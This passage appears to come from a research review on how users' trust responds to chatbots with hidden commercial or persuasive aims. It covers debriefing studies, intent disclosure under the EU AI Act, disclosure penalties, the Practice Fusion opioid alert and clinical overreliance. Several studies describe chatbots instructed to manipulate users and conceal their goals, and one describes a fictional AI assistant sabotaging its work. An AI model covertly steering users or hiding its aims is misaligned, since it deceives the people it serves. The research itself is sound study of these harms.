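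Few other studies fill the gap. Shen and colleagues used neutral chatbots, which would have been ideal, but they asked about trust in AI only before the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a set of nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 participants, compared chatbots that had covert goals with static information cards rather than neutral chatbots. The chatbot advertising experiment by Tang and colleagues, also described in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), included an ad-free chatbot but did not measure general trust in AI both before the conversation and after the reveal.

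The best available clue comes from Costello and colleagues, who measured trust in generative AI before and after the conversation, while participants still didn't know about the deception. Trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people whose chatbot had argued for the conspiracy theory, and by 0.37 among people whose chatbot had argued against it. (Even the second chatbot made some false claims, about 12% of those that could be checked.) Talking to a misleading chatbot evidently does not lower trust in AI by itself, so the fall in the DISARM experiment probably came from finding out about the deception. If trust had first risen during the conversation, finding out lowered it by more than the table shows.

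*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) has a proper comparison group, although its participants only read a story. In the second experiment, 684 people read about an assistant named Ezal, who was either an AI or a human. In one version Ezal deliberately installs malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, and in the other Ezal installs ordinary software. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to act immorally.

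When Ezal was an AI, its sabotage raised its own rating from 2.4 to 5.2 and the rating of AIs in general from 2.5 to 3.6, an increase about 40% as large. When Ezal was human, the sabotage did not change opinions of humans in general. In the first experiment, though, a human assistant's misconduct did harm the reputation of human assistants. People seem to generalise from one member to a narrow group, whether human or AI, but they also seem to treat AIs in general as a narrow group. Manoli and colleagues suggest this is because people see AIs as much alike.

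Distrust can also spread from one task to another within a single system. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, participants used the same AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, even though its accuracy differed from task to task. This is evidence against the prediction that a customer who learns about sponsored novels will still trust the chatbot about opening hours, although the participants were learning about ability, not motives.

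It is reasonable for some distrust to spread to other AI assistants. The participants without flags had just credited a chatbot with good intentions while it was working against them. Learning that they could misjudge a chatbot in this way gave them grounds to be less sure of the assistants they already used. However, an aim that researchers planted in one chatbot is poor evidence of what commercial developers do.

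### What debriefing studies can and cannot measure

A debriefing makes it obvious which answer the researchers expect. Participants in the DISARM experiment answered the same questions about the chatbot's advice immediately after hearing that it had manipulated them, and a polite or embarrassed person would lower the ratings whatever she privately thought. The interface created a similar pressure earlier, since its summary ended by describing what a healthier assistant would have done. Choices with money at stake, such as the one behind the five-point fall in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, are less susceptible to this problem.

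The stakes were also low. Shen and colleagues deliberately avoided serious harms and suspect they may have underestimated manipulation as a result. Low stakes could bias the trust results in either direction. Participants who have lost nothing have less to resent, but they can also say they will ignore the advice without giving up anything they need. They also know that the aim came from a research team and that no company profited from it, so their reactions may be a poor guide to how they would treat a firm that had misled them for money.

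Both experiments ended within a single session, so they cannot show whether distrust fades once people return to their usual assistant or lasts, as it did in the investment game where partners had lied. They also don't show what people do after the discovery. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) required participants to use a particular chatbot for the first part of a task, made it optional for the rest, and counted continued use as trust. Adding a debriefing between the two parts would directly measure whether people still rely on a chatbot after learning its hidden aim.

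Deception also affects later studies. Collins (2025), in *The AI that wasn't*, explains that experimental economists have a strong norm against telling participants anything false, partly because suspicious participants behave differently and people who discover one deception carry their suspicion into the next experiment. Psychologists and researchers who study how people use computers have no such norm. Smith, Shen and Manoli all recruited through Prolific, whose members may complete many studies, so some participants had probably been debriefed before. These participants have little trust left to lose, so including them would make the discovery of a hidden aim look less damaging than it is for people who expect honesty.

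The results may leave out the people who mind the deception most. The advertising study in *Ads that Talk Back* recruited 200 people and, once they knew about the deception, offered to let them withdraw with full pay. The researchers excluded 21 participants, some because they rushed or didn't use the chatbot and others because they withdrew.

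## Telling users the intent in advance

In the debriefing experiments, people learned a chatbot's purpose only after using it. A firm could tell users the purpose at the start, which would leave no gap to discover. How much this disclosure protects users depends on whether it covers only the chatbot's identity ("You are chatting with an AI assistant") or also its intent ("This assistant has instructions to sell you books whose publishers pay us").

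Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is already obvious. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) point out in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* that the article does not make a company reveal whose interests the system serves or what its recommendations are meant to achieve. Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive AI, but only if strict conditions on impaired decisions and significant harm are met. The bookshop could therefore satisfy Article 50 with a one-line label and say nothing about its publishers, although other laws might still forbid the secrecy.

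### An AI label and a quoted instruction

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports the most direct comparison of the two kinds of disclosure, run in the week before Article 50 began to apply. The researchers gave each of 1,500 British adults one of 60 policy proposals to discuss with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They instructed the chatbot to win support for the proposal with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants exchanged two to six rounds of messages with it. Before and after the conversation, they rated the proposal on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged.

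All participants talked to the same chatbot, and its server received no information about which disclosure each person had seen. About a third saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge before the chat, and a banner repeated the message throughout. The rest saw the same card with added text, which warned that "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would argue for, and said it had instructions to hide this goal. Below that, the card quoted the opening of the instructions word for word. Participants had to wait ten seconds before they could click past either card.

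Support for the proposals rose by 12.6 points without a disclosure, by 13.1 points with the AI label and by 6.3 points with the quoted instructions. After Rauchfleisch and Jungherr adjusted for people's starting opinions, the label changed support by less than a tenth of a point. Their data rule out an effect of the label larger than about two points in either direction. The table shows the other results with the same adjustment, and its last column gives the effect of the added intent disclosure as Cohen's d.

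| Outcome | AI label compared with no disclosure | Intent disclosure compared with AI label | Size of the intent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the proposal (0–100) | +0.06 | −6.83 | −0.25 |
| Warmth toward the chatbot (0–100) | +1.35 | −5.02 | −0.22 |
| "Tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | +0.05 | +0.62 | 0.36 |
| Argued back mentally (1–7) | +0.15 | +0.49 | 0.31 |
| Anger (1–7) | +0.02 | +0.13 (not significant) | 0.11 |
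| Campaign's methods acceptable (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | −0.04 | +0.35 | 0.28 |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant, probably because the label told people something they already knew. When asked whom they had talked with, 98% of participants who had seen no label said an AI chatbot, and 30% of them falsely remembered a label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that labels may be more useful in social media feeds, where readers often cannot tell who or what produced a post.

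People learned something new from the intent disclosure, and they mostly responded by thinking harder. Among those who saw it, 15.5% used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in their messages, about twice the share in the other groups. People who saw the disclosure did not leave early, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw none. Anger stayed near the bottom of the scale in every group.

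Half of the chatbot's influence survived even though people had read its instructions. Inattention explains a little of this, because a fifth of the group could not recall the disclosure of intent afterwards. Among people who did take it in, the disclosure cut the shift by an estimated 8.6 points. The chatbot's use of evidence is probably a better explanation. A statistic about hospital waiting times is just as valid when a paid campaigner cites it, so a reader who learns about the motive has reason to check the statistic but not to ignore it.

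Participants were also fairly lenient. Their average agreement that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them rose from about 2.6 to about 3.2, still below the middle of the scale. They also directed some of their disapproval at the organisation behind it. The questions about penalties included whether an organisation using this approach is untrustworthy, which was the study's closest measure of trust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see a problem for public bodies that want to use chatbots honestly. A health ministry that discloses its aim could expect less influence and a worse reputation than one that does not, even if its facts are right.

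The disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by about as much as it worsened people's ratings of the chatbot and the campaign, whereas stated trust usually falls further than reliance. But moving a slider about a policy had no consequences for participants, so this is weak evidence about reliance. The experiment also cannot show whether disclosing its intent harms a campaign less than being exposed would, because participants who had seen no intent disclosure learned of the chatbot's instructions only after they had rated the campaign.

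### A disclosed interest that made no difference

Greubel and colleagues published a much less encouraging result in the same month. Their participants saved a fixed amount in each of six periods and chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary share index. One fund took 2 units from every payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units from every payment and 3% of the final value. Before any gains or losses on the index, someone who pays in 100 units each period keeps 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 units of each payment with the first fund and 94 × 0.97 = 91.2 with the second. The index affects both funds equally, so the second fund is better for this person whatever the market does. The first fund is better for anyone paying in 66 units or less.

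Participants had already fixed their payments when they saw the fees, so one of the two funds was the wrong choice for each of them. Without advice, 64% chose correctly. Others could consult a GPT-5 mini chatbot instructed to promote one of the funds, picked at random.

The researchers told some investors only that the chatbot was an AI adviser. They told others that it came from the investor's bank, and that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose. Other groups took advice from human participants who earned a commission, and these investors also knew that the adviser had a stake.

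| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's AI adviser, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Lay human adviser, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional human adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% |

When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, disclosing the bank's interest raised the share of correct choices by 0.8 percentage points, which is well within the range of chance. The experiment could have failed to detect a modest benefit of up to about 9 points, but it would have detected an effect like the one in the policy study, because halving the damage done by the biased chatbot would have raised the share by about 15 points.

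Investors seem to have hardly noticed when their bank's chatbot pushed the worse fund. They rated their satisfaction with its advice at 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.98 when it pushed the better one.

Knowing the right answer did not protect people much either. Among investors who paid in 67 units or more, 88% chose correctly on their own, but only 48% did so after the bank's chatbot argued for the worse fund. The bookshop calculation predicts that people with a good alternative will be the first to drop a suspect adviser, but these investors were not, perhaps because they did not know how good their own judgement was. Many may have picked the fund with the lower management fee out of habit, which happened to be correct for them, and then had no argument to counter the chatbot's.

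### Why one disclosure worked and the other did not

The most visible difference between the two disclosures was how specific they were. The policy card named the position that the chatbot would push. The investors knew that the bank stood to gain from their decision, but not how much or from which fund. To use that information, an investor had to infer that the fund the chatbot recommended was probably the one the bank would gain from. Few people may make that inference while comparing fees.

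Naming the favoured option is not enough, though. The "Sponsored" labels in the book experiment identified every promoted title and still had no clear effect. Kormylo's warning in the investment game gave the direction of the bias, and people went on using the algorithm as before. The policy card also showed the instruction itself, including the order to conceal it. Many honest advisers earn bonuses, so a bonus shows only that advice might be biased. An instruction to change somebody's opinion is stronger evidence because it shows that the bias exists, and hardly any honest advisers have orders to hide their aims. The warnings during a conversation in the DISARM experiment fit this explanation, since they also exposed particular tactics and aims, and they worked.

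Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the intent, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which of the three mattered. They could test the effect of disclosing the concealment by leaving the line about it off some of the cards.

People may already expect banks to be biased, so that a disclosure tells them nothing new, but this explanation doesn't fit the fund experiment well. If investors had distrusted banks from the start, the bank's chatbot should have had less influence than the one without a bank behind it, and it had just as much. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite research on sponsored posts which found that disclosure adds little when the persuasive intent is already plain. Yet the card worked in the policy experiment even though all the participants knew that the conversation was outreach for a campaign, and those who saw no disclosure scored above the middle of a scale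 for awareness that someone was trying to persuade them.

The bank's name may have counteracted the effect of the news about the bonus. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that a blogger who disclosed a conflict of interest could become more persuasive, because readers took the disclosure as a sign of expertise. The effect weakened when readers stopped to think. A bank sounds knowledgeable about funds, and Greubel and colleagues introduced the bank and its bonus together, so any gain in apparent expertise could have hidden a loss of trust. The policy card, with its ten-second wait and permanent banner, gave people more reason to stop and think.

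The type of decision may matter as much as the wording. Someone who doubts a campaign's chatbot can keep her existing opinion, but an investor choosing between two funds has to pick one. If she finds the comparison hard and has just heard a fluent explanation of the fees, she may follow the chatbot because she has nothing better to go on. The studies' results divide along this line, which is a serious obstacle to any firm conclusion. Disclosure clearly worked in the two studies that measured opinions on a scale, and it failed or had an uncertain effect in the three where people chose books or investments with something at stake. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also feel that they ought to report an unchanged one, and they lose nothing by doing so on a slider.

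Researchers could settle much of this by showing fund investors a card that quotes the chatbot's instruction to promote a particular fund and keep quiet about it. If the share choosing the worse fund fell by half, the problem would be the vagueness of the bank's disclosure. If the share hardly changed, disclosure would look like a weak safeguard for the decisions where people most need one.

### Honest advisers who lose trust by disclosing

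Economists and psychologists studied disclosure by human advisers long before chatbots gave advice, and they found side effects that a law about chatbots might also have. For example, disclosure can harm advisers who have done nothing wrong. *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people, mostly about a choice between two lotteries, called portfolios. Portfolio A was plainly better, and the adviser recommended it in the first three experiments.

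In one version of the first experiment, the adviser added that he would get a $10 bonus if the client chose A. The advice was still right, and the bonus gave him no reason to say anything else. Even so, 33% of clients wanted a different adviser for the next decision, compared with 14% of clients who had not heard about the bonus. The share choosing A also fell, from 93% to 85%. Showing clients all the prizes so that they could check the recommendation did not help, and neither did wording that made the disclosure sound voluntary. In a second experiment, clients could take a guaranteed sum or accept whatever share of $10 the adviser had decided to leave them. After a disclosure, they would accept a guaranteed $3.13 to avoid depending on him, compared with $3.69 without one.

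Sah and Feiler call this the *disclosure penalty*. They argue that people read a conflict of interest as a flaw of character and wonder what sort of adviser would accept such a bonus. Bayes' rule offers a more charitable explanation of the clients' reaction. Suppose that 70% of advisers are honest and always recommend the better portfolio, while the rest recommend whichever portfolio earns them a bonus, which is the better one half the time. A client who hears good advice and knows nothing about bonuses should then be 82% sure that her adviser is honest. If she learns that the bonus was for A, her estimate stays at 70%, because a selfish adviser would have given the same advice. She can therefore trust her adviser less than uninformed clients do without judging anyone unfairly.

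The two explanations lead to different predictions about an adviser who gives up a bonus. In the fourth experiment the bonus was for recommending the worse portfolio, and some advisers recommended the better one anyway and disclosed what they stood to lose. Only an honest adviser is likely to do this, so trust should have risen a good deal. It barely changed, and 20% of clients wanted to switch after the disclosure, compared with 19% without it. Sah and Feiler conclude that clients gave the adviser credit for the sacrifice but that the penalty cancelled it. They then told clients that the adviser had no say in how the bonus worked. With this added, 7% wanted to switch, compared with 18% after disclosure alone, and ratings of trustworthiness rose above the level without any disclosure. This supports their view that the penalty arises partly because clients blame the adviser for having a conflict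 at all.

A chatbot doesn't choose its incentives, so users might forgive it in the same way. The company that wrote the instructions has no such excuse, and the disapproval of the campaign in the policy experiment suggests that people also judge the organization behind a chatbot. An honest bookshop may therefore lose customers' trust by disclosing one harmless commission arrangement, while a rival that keeps quiet about a worse one loses none.

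### Following advice that one distrusts

Disclosure can also make people more likely to take bad advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited passers-by in Pittsburgh and paired each adviser with a stranger who had to choose between two dice lotteries. Nearly everyone preferred lottery A when choosing alone. But most of the advisers could win a prize only if the stranger chose B, and most of those advisers recommended B.

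When such advisers did not disclose their interest, 42% of the strangers chose B, compared with 76% when advisers had to write down that they would profit from it. In a second experiment with bigger prizes, disclosure raised the share from 30% to 75%. People who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but they also said they wanted to help the adviser and would have felt uncomfortable refusing. Sah and colleagues compare the situation to meeting a beggar. Telling someone that you gain if they choose B is a warning, but face to face it also sounds like a request.

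This is the clearest separation of trust from reliance in the literature on disclosure, because the two moved in opposite directions. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) later described a related pressure, using experiments on medical and financial advice. After a disclosure, people worry that turning down the advice will look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty.

The pressure depends on the social setting. In a third experiment, 75% of choosers chose B when the adviser told them about the conflict, compared with 53% when they learned of it from their written instructions and knew that the adviser was unaware of this. Trust was about equally low in both cases. Sah and colleagues also found less pressure when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

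Most of these conditions already hold for someone who consults a chatbot at home. She decides alone, and the chatbot has no prize to lose. The fund experiment did include a real person who would profit, but the investor never met that person and did not know which fund would help them. The pressure could still arise with companion chatbots, because people form attachments to them, and a disclosure from a chatbot that a user regards as a friend could sound like a plea. A notice from the app or operating system, outside the conversation, would carry less of that risk than a disclosure from the chatbot itself.

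### The penalty for admitting AI use

Other researchers have studied how people react when someone admits that an AI system did some of their work. These admissions concern how the work was done rather than whose interests it served. In 2025 Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona published 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, which Ober (2025) describes in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less when it disclosed AI use in its advertising, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Saying that the AI had only proofread the work or that a human had checked it did not help.

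An AI label changed nothing in the policy experiment, but the people talking to a chatbot already knew what it was. Students usually assume that the professor reads their essays, so the disclosure is unwelcome news. In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the fall in trust to a sense that the person has departed from normal practice, put in less effort and produced work that is less truly their own. These complaints are closer to doubts about integrity than about ability.

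Saying nothing is safer than disclosing only if nobody finds out. Schilke and Reimann found that trust dropped further when someone else exposed the AI use, for instance with detection software, than when people admitted it themselves. Of the findings on advance disclosure, this one bears most directly on discovered gaps, because it compares admitting a fact with having the same fact exposed. However, it concerns trust in people rather than in AI systems, and those people hid their use of AI rather than an aim. If anything, exposure should be worse when the person hid an aim, since there is more to hold against them.

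The evidence from replications is mixed. A new experiment in the follow-up and a repetition of it both found the penalty, but they come from the same two researchers. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reviews independent work with similar results, including a study by Rae in which readers thought less of writers who had used AI but trusted the text just as much. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found a more limited effect for news articles. Trust ratings and decisions to subscribe fell only when the notice described the use of AI in detail. A one-line notice changed neither, but led more readers to check the sources. About two-thirds of the participants still said they preferred the detailed version.

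A penalty therefore seems likely in many settings but not all, and it may shrink as AI use becomes ordinary. Publishers also face an awkward choice, because in the news experiment the notice that readers said they wanted was the one that lowered trust. A publisher who cared only about subscriptions would choose the one-line notice.

### The incentive to stay silent and the case for audits

A company deciding whether to disclose its intent has to weigh a certain loss of trust against an uncertain one. Suppose that disclosure would lower customers' trust in the bookshop by 18%, roughly the loss in Schilke and Reimann's experiments, and that exposure by a journalist would lower it by 36%, a figure invented for this example. The shop can then expect to lose less trust by staying silent if it thinks the chance of exposure is below one-half. Most users never notice a hidden aim, so many companies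 will estimate a much lower chance. Disclosure would also reduce sales if it weakened the chatbot's influence as much as it did in the policy experiment.

Voluntary disclosure thus tends to reward firms that conceal their use of AI. Schilke and Reimann warn that the trust penalty encourages concealment and falls on those who disclose, even when their work is just as good. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less* notes that organisations have not agreed whether disclosure should be voluntary or compulsory.

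A binding rule, backed by fines and inspections, would make it riskier for shops to stay silent. And if it required every shop to publish its chatbot's commercial instructions, a disclosure would no longer single out the honest ones. Sah and Feiler's results suggest that this would reduce the trust that shops lose by disclosing, provided that people know the practice is general. In their last experiment, a doctor advised against a scan and mentioned that, "like most hospitals", his was paid for each one. Participants trusted him more than a doctor who gave the same advice without mentioning payment.

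Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest the EU's regulation on political advertising as a model. The regulation, which does not cover chatbots, requires advertisers to identify political advertisements, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, explain the main criteria. An equivalent rule for the bookshop would have to require more than the words "may contain sponsored content". On the evidence so far, a useful disclosure names the titles or publishers that the chatbot favours and includes a plain statement that the chatbot has instructions to promote them.

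Such a statement is worth little if nobody checks it. In the experiment, the card was accurate because the researchers had written both the card and the chatbot's instructions. A company could publish a harmless instruction and run a different one, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be auditable as well as binding. An auditor could compare the published text with the instruction in use and check both against the sales records, since a preference that a model picked up in training would not appear in any instruction.

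Even an accurate disclosure may leave people as easy to steer as the investors were. Sah (2023) argues in *The paradox of disclosure* that policy should aim to resolve conflicts of interest, not just reveal them. Financial law already does some of this. Greubel and colleagues explain that a European firm whose chatbot recommends a particular fund based on a client's circumstances must generally act in that client's best interests, as a human adviser would. The firm may not give its staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to confirm that a comparable limit applies to the instructions a firm writes for a chatbot. In the United States, brokers cannot meet their duty to retail customers through disclosure alone.

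Greubel and colleagues also propose that firms should not recommend a product if an equivalent one leaves the customer better off in every case, unless they can document why this customer is an exception. That test works for index funds because anyone with the fee schedule can calculate which fund is worse. Novels can't be compared this way, so a rule for the bookshop would have to rely more on disclosure and on auditors who can see what the chatbot sells.

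## Trust calibration in high-stakes decision support

In the experiments on books, funds and policies, researchers wrote the hidden instructions themselves. Practice Fusion, a San Francisco electronic health records company, sold a hidden instruction to a drug company. Its software gave doctors *clinical decision support*, meaning prompts and recommendations that appear while they treat a patient. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, Practice Fusion solicited nearly $1 million from an opioid maker for an alert that would cause doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which enter the bloodstream slowly and act for longer. The opioid maker's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. VermontBiz's *Purdue Pharma pleads guilty to felonies related to marketing of prescription opioids* identifies the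 company as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin.

Practice Fusion's stated intent was to help doctors assess and treat pain. The evidence of its actual intent is unusually good, because the company agreed in a statement of facts with the U.S. Department of Justice that the purpose was to increase prescriptions for the sponsor's products.

The Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020) describes an innocuous pop-up that asked doctors about a patient's pain and then listed treatments. According to Li and Zhou's *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (2025), the software first prompted the doctor to record a pain score, then displayed a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. A menu of treatments appeared if the patient reported a score of four or more twice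 within four months or had a diagnosis of chronic pain. "Opioid therapy" was on the menu whatever the patient's condition, next to non-opioid drugs and other options taken from an article in a leading medical journal. The menu offered long-acting opioids even for mild or short-lived pain, against the warnings on the drugs' own labels. A federal prosecutor told NPR that the opioid maker had also rejected a plan to include addiction warnings (Mann, 2020).

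The alert did not use machine learning. As Li and Zhou (2024) explain in *Can AI Distort Human Capital?*, it followed fixed rules, so anyone with access to the rules could have read what it did. It still appeared about 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019. In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid maker. The settlement also covered thirteen other alerts with drug-company sponsors, but the claims about those alerts remain allegations.

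### What doctors prescribed during and after the alert

Nobody appears to have measured doctors' trust in Practice Fusion before and after the settlement, but Li and Zhou measured their prescribing. They compared 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion with about 52,000 others in the same areas and specialties who used different record systems. The data cover prescriptions billed to Medicare, the American public insurance scheme that mainly serves people over 65.

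| Period | Long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year, Practice Fusion | Long-acting opioid prescriptions per doctor per year, other systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert active | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, mostly after its removal | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as opioid rules tightened, but less among Practice Fusion's users. After adjusting for differences between doctors, areas and patients, Li and Zhou estimate that while the alert was running, these users wrote 5.9% more long-acting opioid prescriptions than they otherwise would have, and 11.6% more in the years after. Their prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which the alert did not promote, did not rise. The estimates are valid only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, which can be checked in only three earlier years. If the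 groups had diverged after 2016 as fast as they did in the earlier year when they diverged fastest, the effect would be only marginally significant.

The alert disappeared in 2019, but the public did not learn about the deal until January 2020. Any effect of discovery would show up as a drop in 2020 or 2021, but Li and Zhou's yearly estimates stay high in both years. One explanation is that many doctors never heard the news, since Google searches for "Practice Fusion" did not jump when the settlement became public. The alert's lasting effect was significantly smaller in states where people searched for the name more often in 2020 and 2021. Li and Zhou take this as a sign that awareness helps reduce the effect. Search volume is a rough measure of awareness, because people also search for a product's name to log in, and a state's search volume is weak evidence of what any one doctor knew.

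Prescribing after 2019 was also not reliance in the usual sense, because the alert was gone. A doctor could have lost all trust in Practice Fusion and still prescribed more than before, if three years of prompts had changed her idea of which patients need a strong opioid and she did not connect that change with the software. Addicted patients asking for repeat prescriptions are unlikely to explain the persistence, because it was about as strong among doctors who had moved to another city and so had mostly new patients.

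Purdue had also influenced doctors openly, by paying for things like meals and travel. After these payments stopped, doctors who had received them cut their long-acting prescriptions by about 43% compared with 2013–2015. Li and Zhou argue that influence lasts longer when people are unaware of it. That is plausible, but the doctors Purdue paid may also have been prescribing more to begin with and had more reason to fear scrutiny.

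### Overreliance and underreliance as rates

The prescribing records do not show which individual prescriptions were mistakes, so they cannot show how well doctors told good advice from bad. An experiment can, if the researchers know which recommendations are right. Two rates then describe how people use the advice:

overreliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

underreliance rate = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

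Both are necessary. Someone who accepts everything has an underreliance rate of zero, which looks excellent until one sees the overreliance rate of 100%.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians short descriptions of fictional patients, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Everyone judged 21 cases, in 11 of which the researchers had deliberately made the recommendation wrong. Participants accepted or rejected it, rated their trust, and then learned whether it had been right. They gained points for good decisions and lost points for bad ones. The rates were:

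- overreliance: 374 ÷ 748 = 50%
- underreliance: 112 ÷ 680 ≈ 16.5%

Participants made the right decision in 942 of 1,428 cases (66%), more often than if they had accepted every recommendation (48%) or rejected every one (52%). They also rated wrong recommendations an adjusted 0.77 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale that combined trust, transparency and the likelihood of acting on the advice.

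Lower trust did not lead the nurses to reject more of the bad advice. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that nurses may accept a wrong recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. The size of the drop in trust also helps explain the result. For a less experienced nurse and an easier case, the study's statistical model implies an average trust rating of about 4.8 for right advice and 4.0, the middle of the scale, for wrong advice. The typical reaction to a wrong recommendation was therefore uncertainty. The form offered only "accept" and "reject", and people who are unsure could choose either.

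The averages are also consistent with people who never act against their own trust. Suppose everyone rates their trust in the recommendations they accept 2.3 points higher than in those they reject. Participants accepted 83.5% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones, so average trust would differ by 0.335 × 2.3 ≈ 0.77 points, which is the difference that Choudhury and colleagues found. On this reading, participants trusted and accepted half of the wrong recommendations because they failed to recognise the mistakes, and they would need help spotting errors. But they may instead have recognised many of the mistakes and accepted the advice anyway, in which case the remedy would be to make it easier to say no. Choudhury and colleagues did not test which of these happened.

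Learning that the AI could be wrong did not clearly help participants reject its later mistakes. When they met their first wrong recommendation, after four right ones, 28 of the 68 (41%) accepted it. After seeing that it was wrong, they still accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations. The later cases may have been harder, so this does not show that the feedback was useless.

There are good reasons not to apply the 50% figure to hospitals. Nurses do not usually make these diagnoses, the cases came from a 2010 textbook by way of ChatGPT, and a product that was wrong more than half the time would not stay in use for long. Participants in one group also had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Without those, overreliance is 51.7% and underreliance is 13.2%.

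Specialists can instead rely too little on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists classified images of skin lesions as benign or malignant, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they switched only 10% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their first answer 86% of the time. The AI's help raised accuracy by one percentage point. The dermatologists' main problem was clearly underreliance, but the 10% and 86% rates count only cases in which doctor and AI disagreed, so the rates are not directly comparable with those of Choudhury and colleagues.

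Experience probably explains some of the contrast, and the order of events may explain more. The dermatologists had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the nurses saw the advice together with the case. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026), a theoretical paper about evaluating medical AI, cites experiments in which making people decide first reduced overreliance. Deciding first could also make people too attached to their initial answer.

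### Explanations, confidence scores and prompts to check

Most attempts to improve calibration give clinicians more information about the AI's advice. The most common addition is an explanation, such as a heat map that marks the suspicious part of an X-ray. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. Thirteen of these tested whether explanations improved decisions. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that clinicians did worse with explanations than with the same kind of AI without them.

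The mixed results make more sense when right and wrong advice are considered separately. In some studies, explanations led clinicians to accept more of the right recommendations, and in some, an unconvincing explanation exposed a bad recommendation. In three studies, however, explanations made clinicians more likely to follow the AI when it was wrong. A clear explanation can both reduce underreliance and increase overreliance, in which case whether decisions improve depends on how often the AI is right. Jackson and colleagues found that explanations of the particular case worked better than general descriptions of how the system operates.

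Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reached a similar conclusion from a wider set of 140 studies. Of the 53 that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported that these made the AI easier to interpret and improved accuracy. But 22 found that the format mattered, and that some explanations added mental effort or led people to infer more certainty than the AI deserved. (Some studies reported both.)

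Confidence scores look like a more direct remedy, since they tell the clinician which recommendations to doubt, but Jackson and colleagues found only two relevant medical studies. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high, possibly because they stopped checking. In the other, an explanation helped experts when the AI's certainty was low but did not help non-experts, who may not have known enough to use it.

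A simpler approach is to ask doctors to judge whether the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, gave 20 Japanese physicians the histories of 20 real patients, each with a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI. For half of the cases, the list did not include the correct diagnosis. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for each case, whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the list. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the other ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

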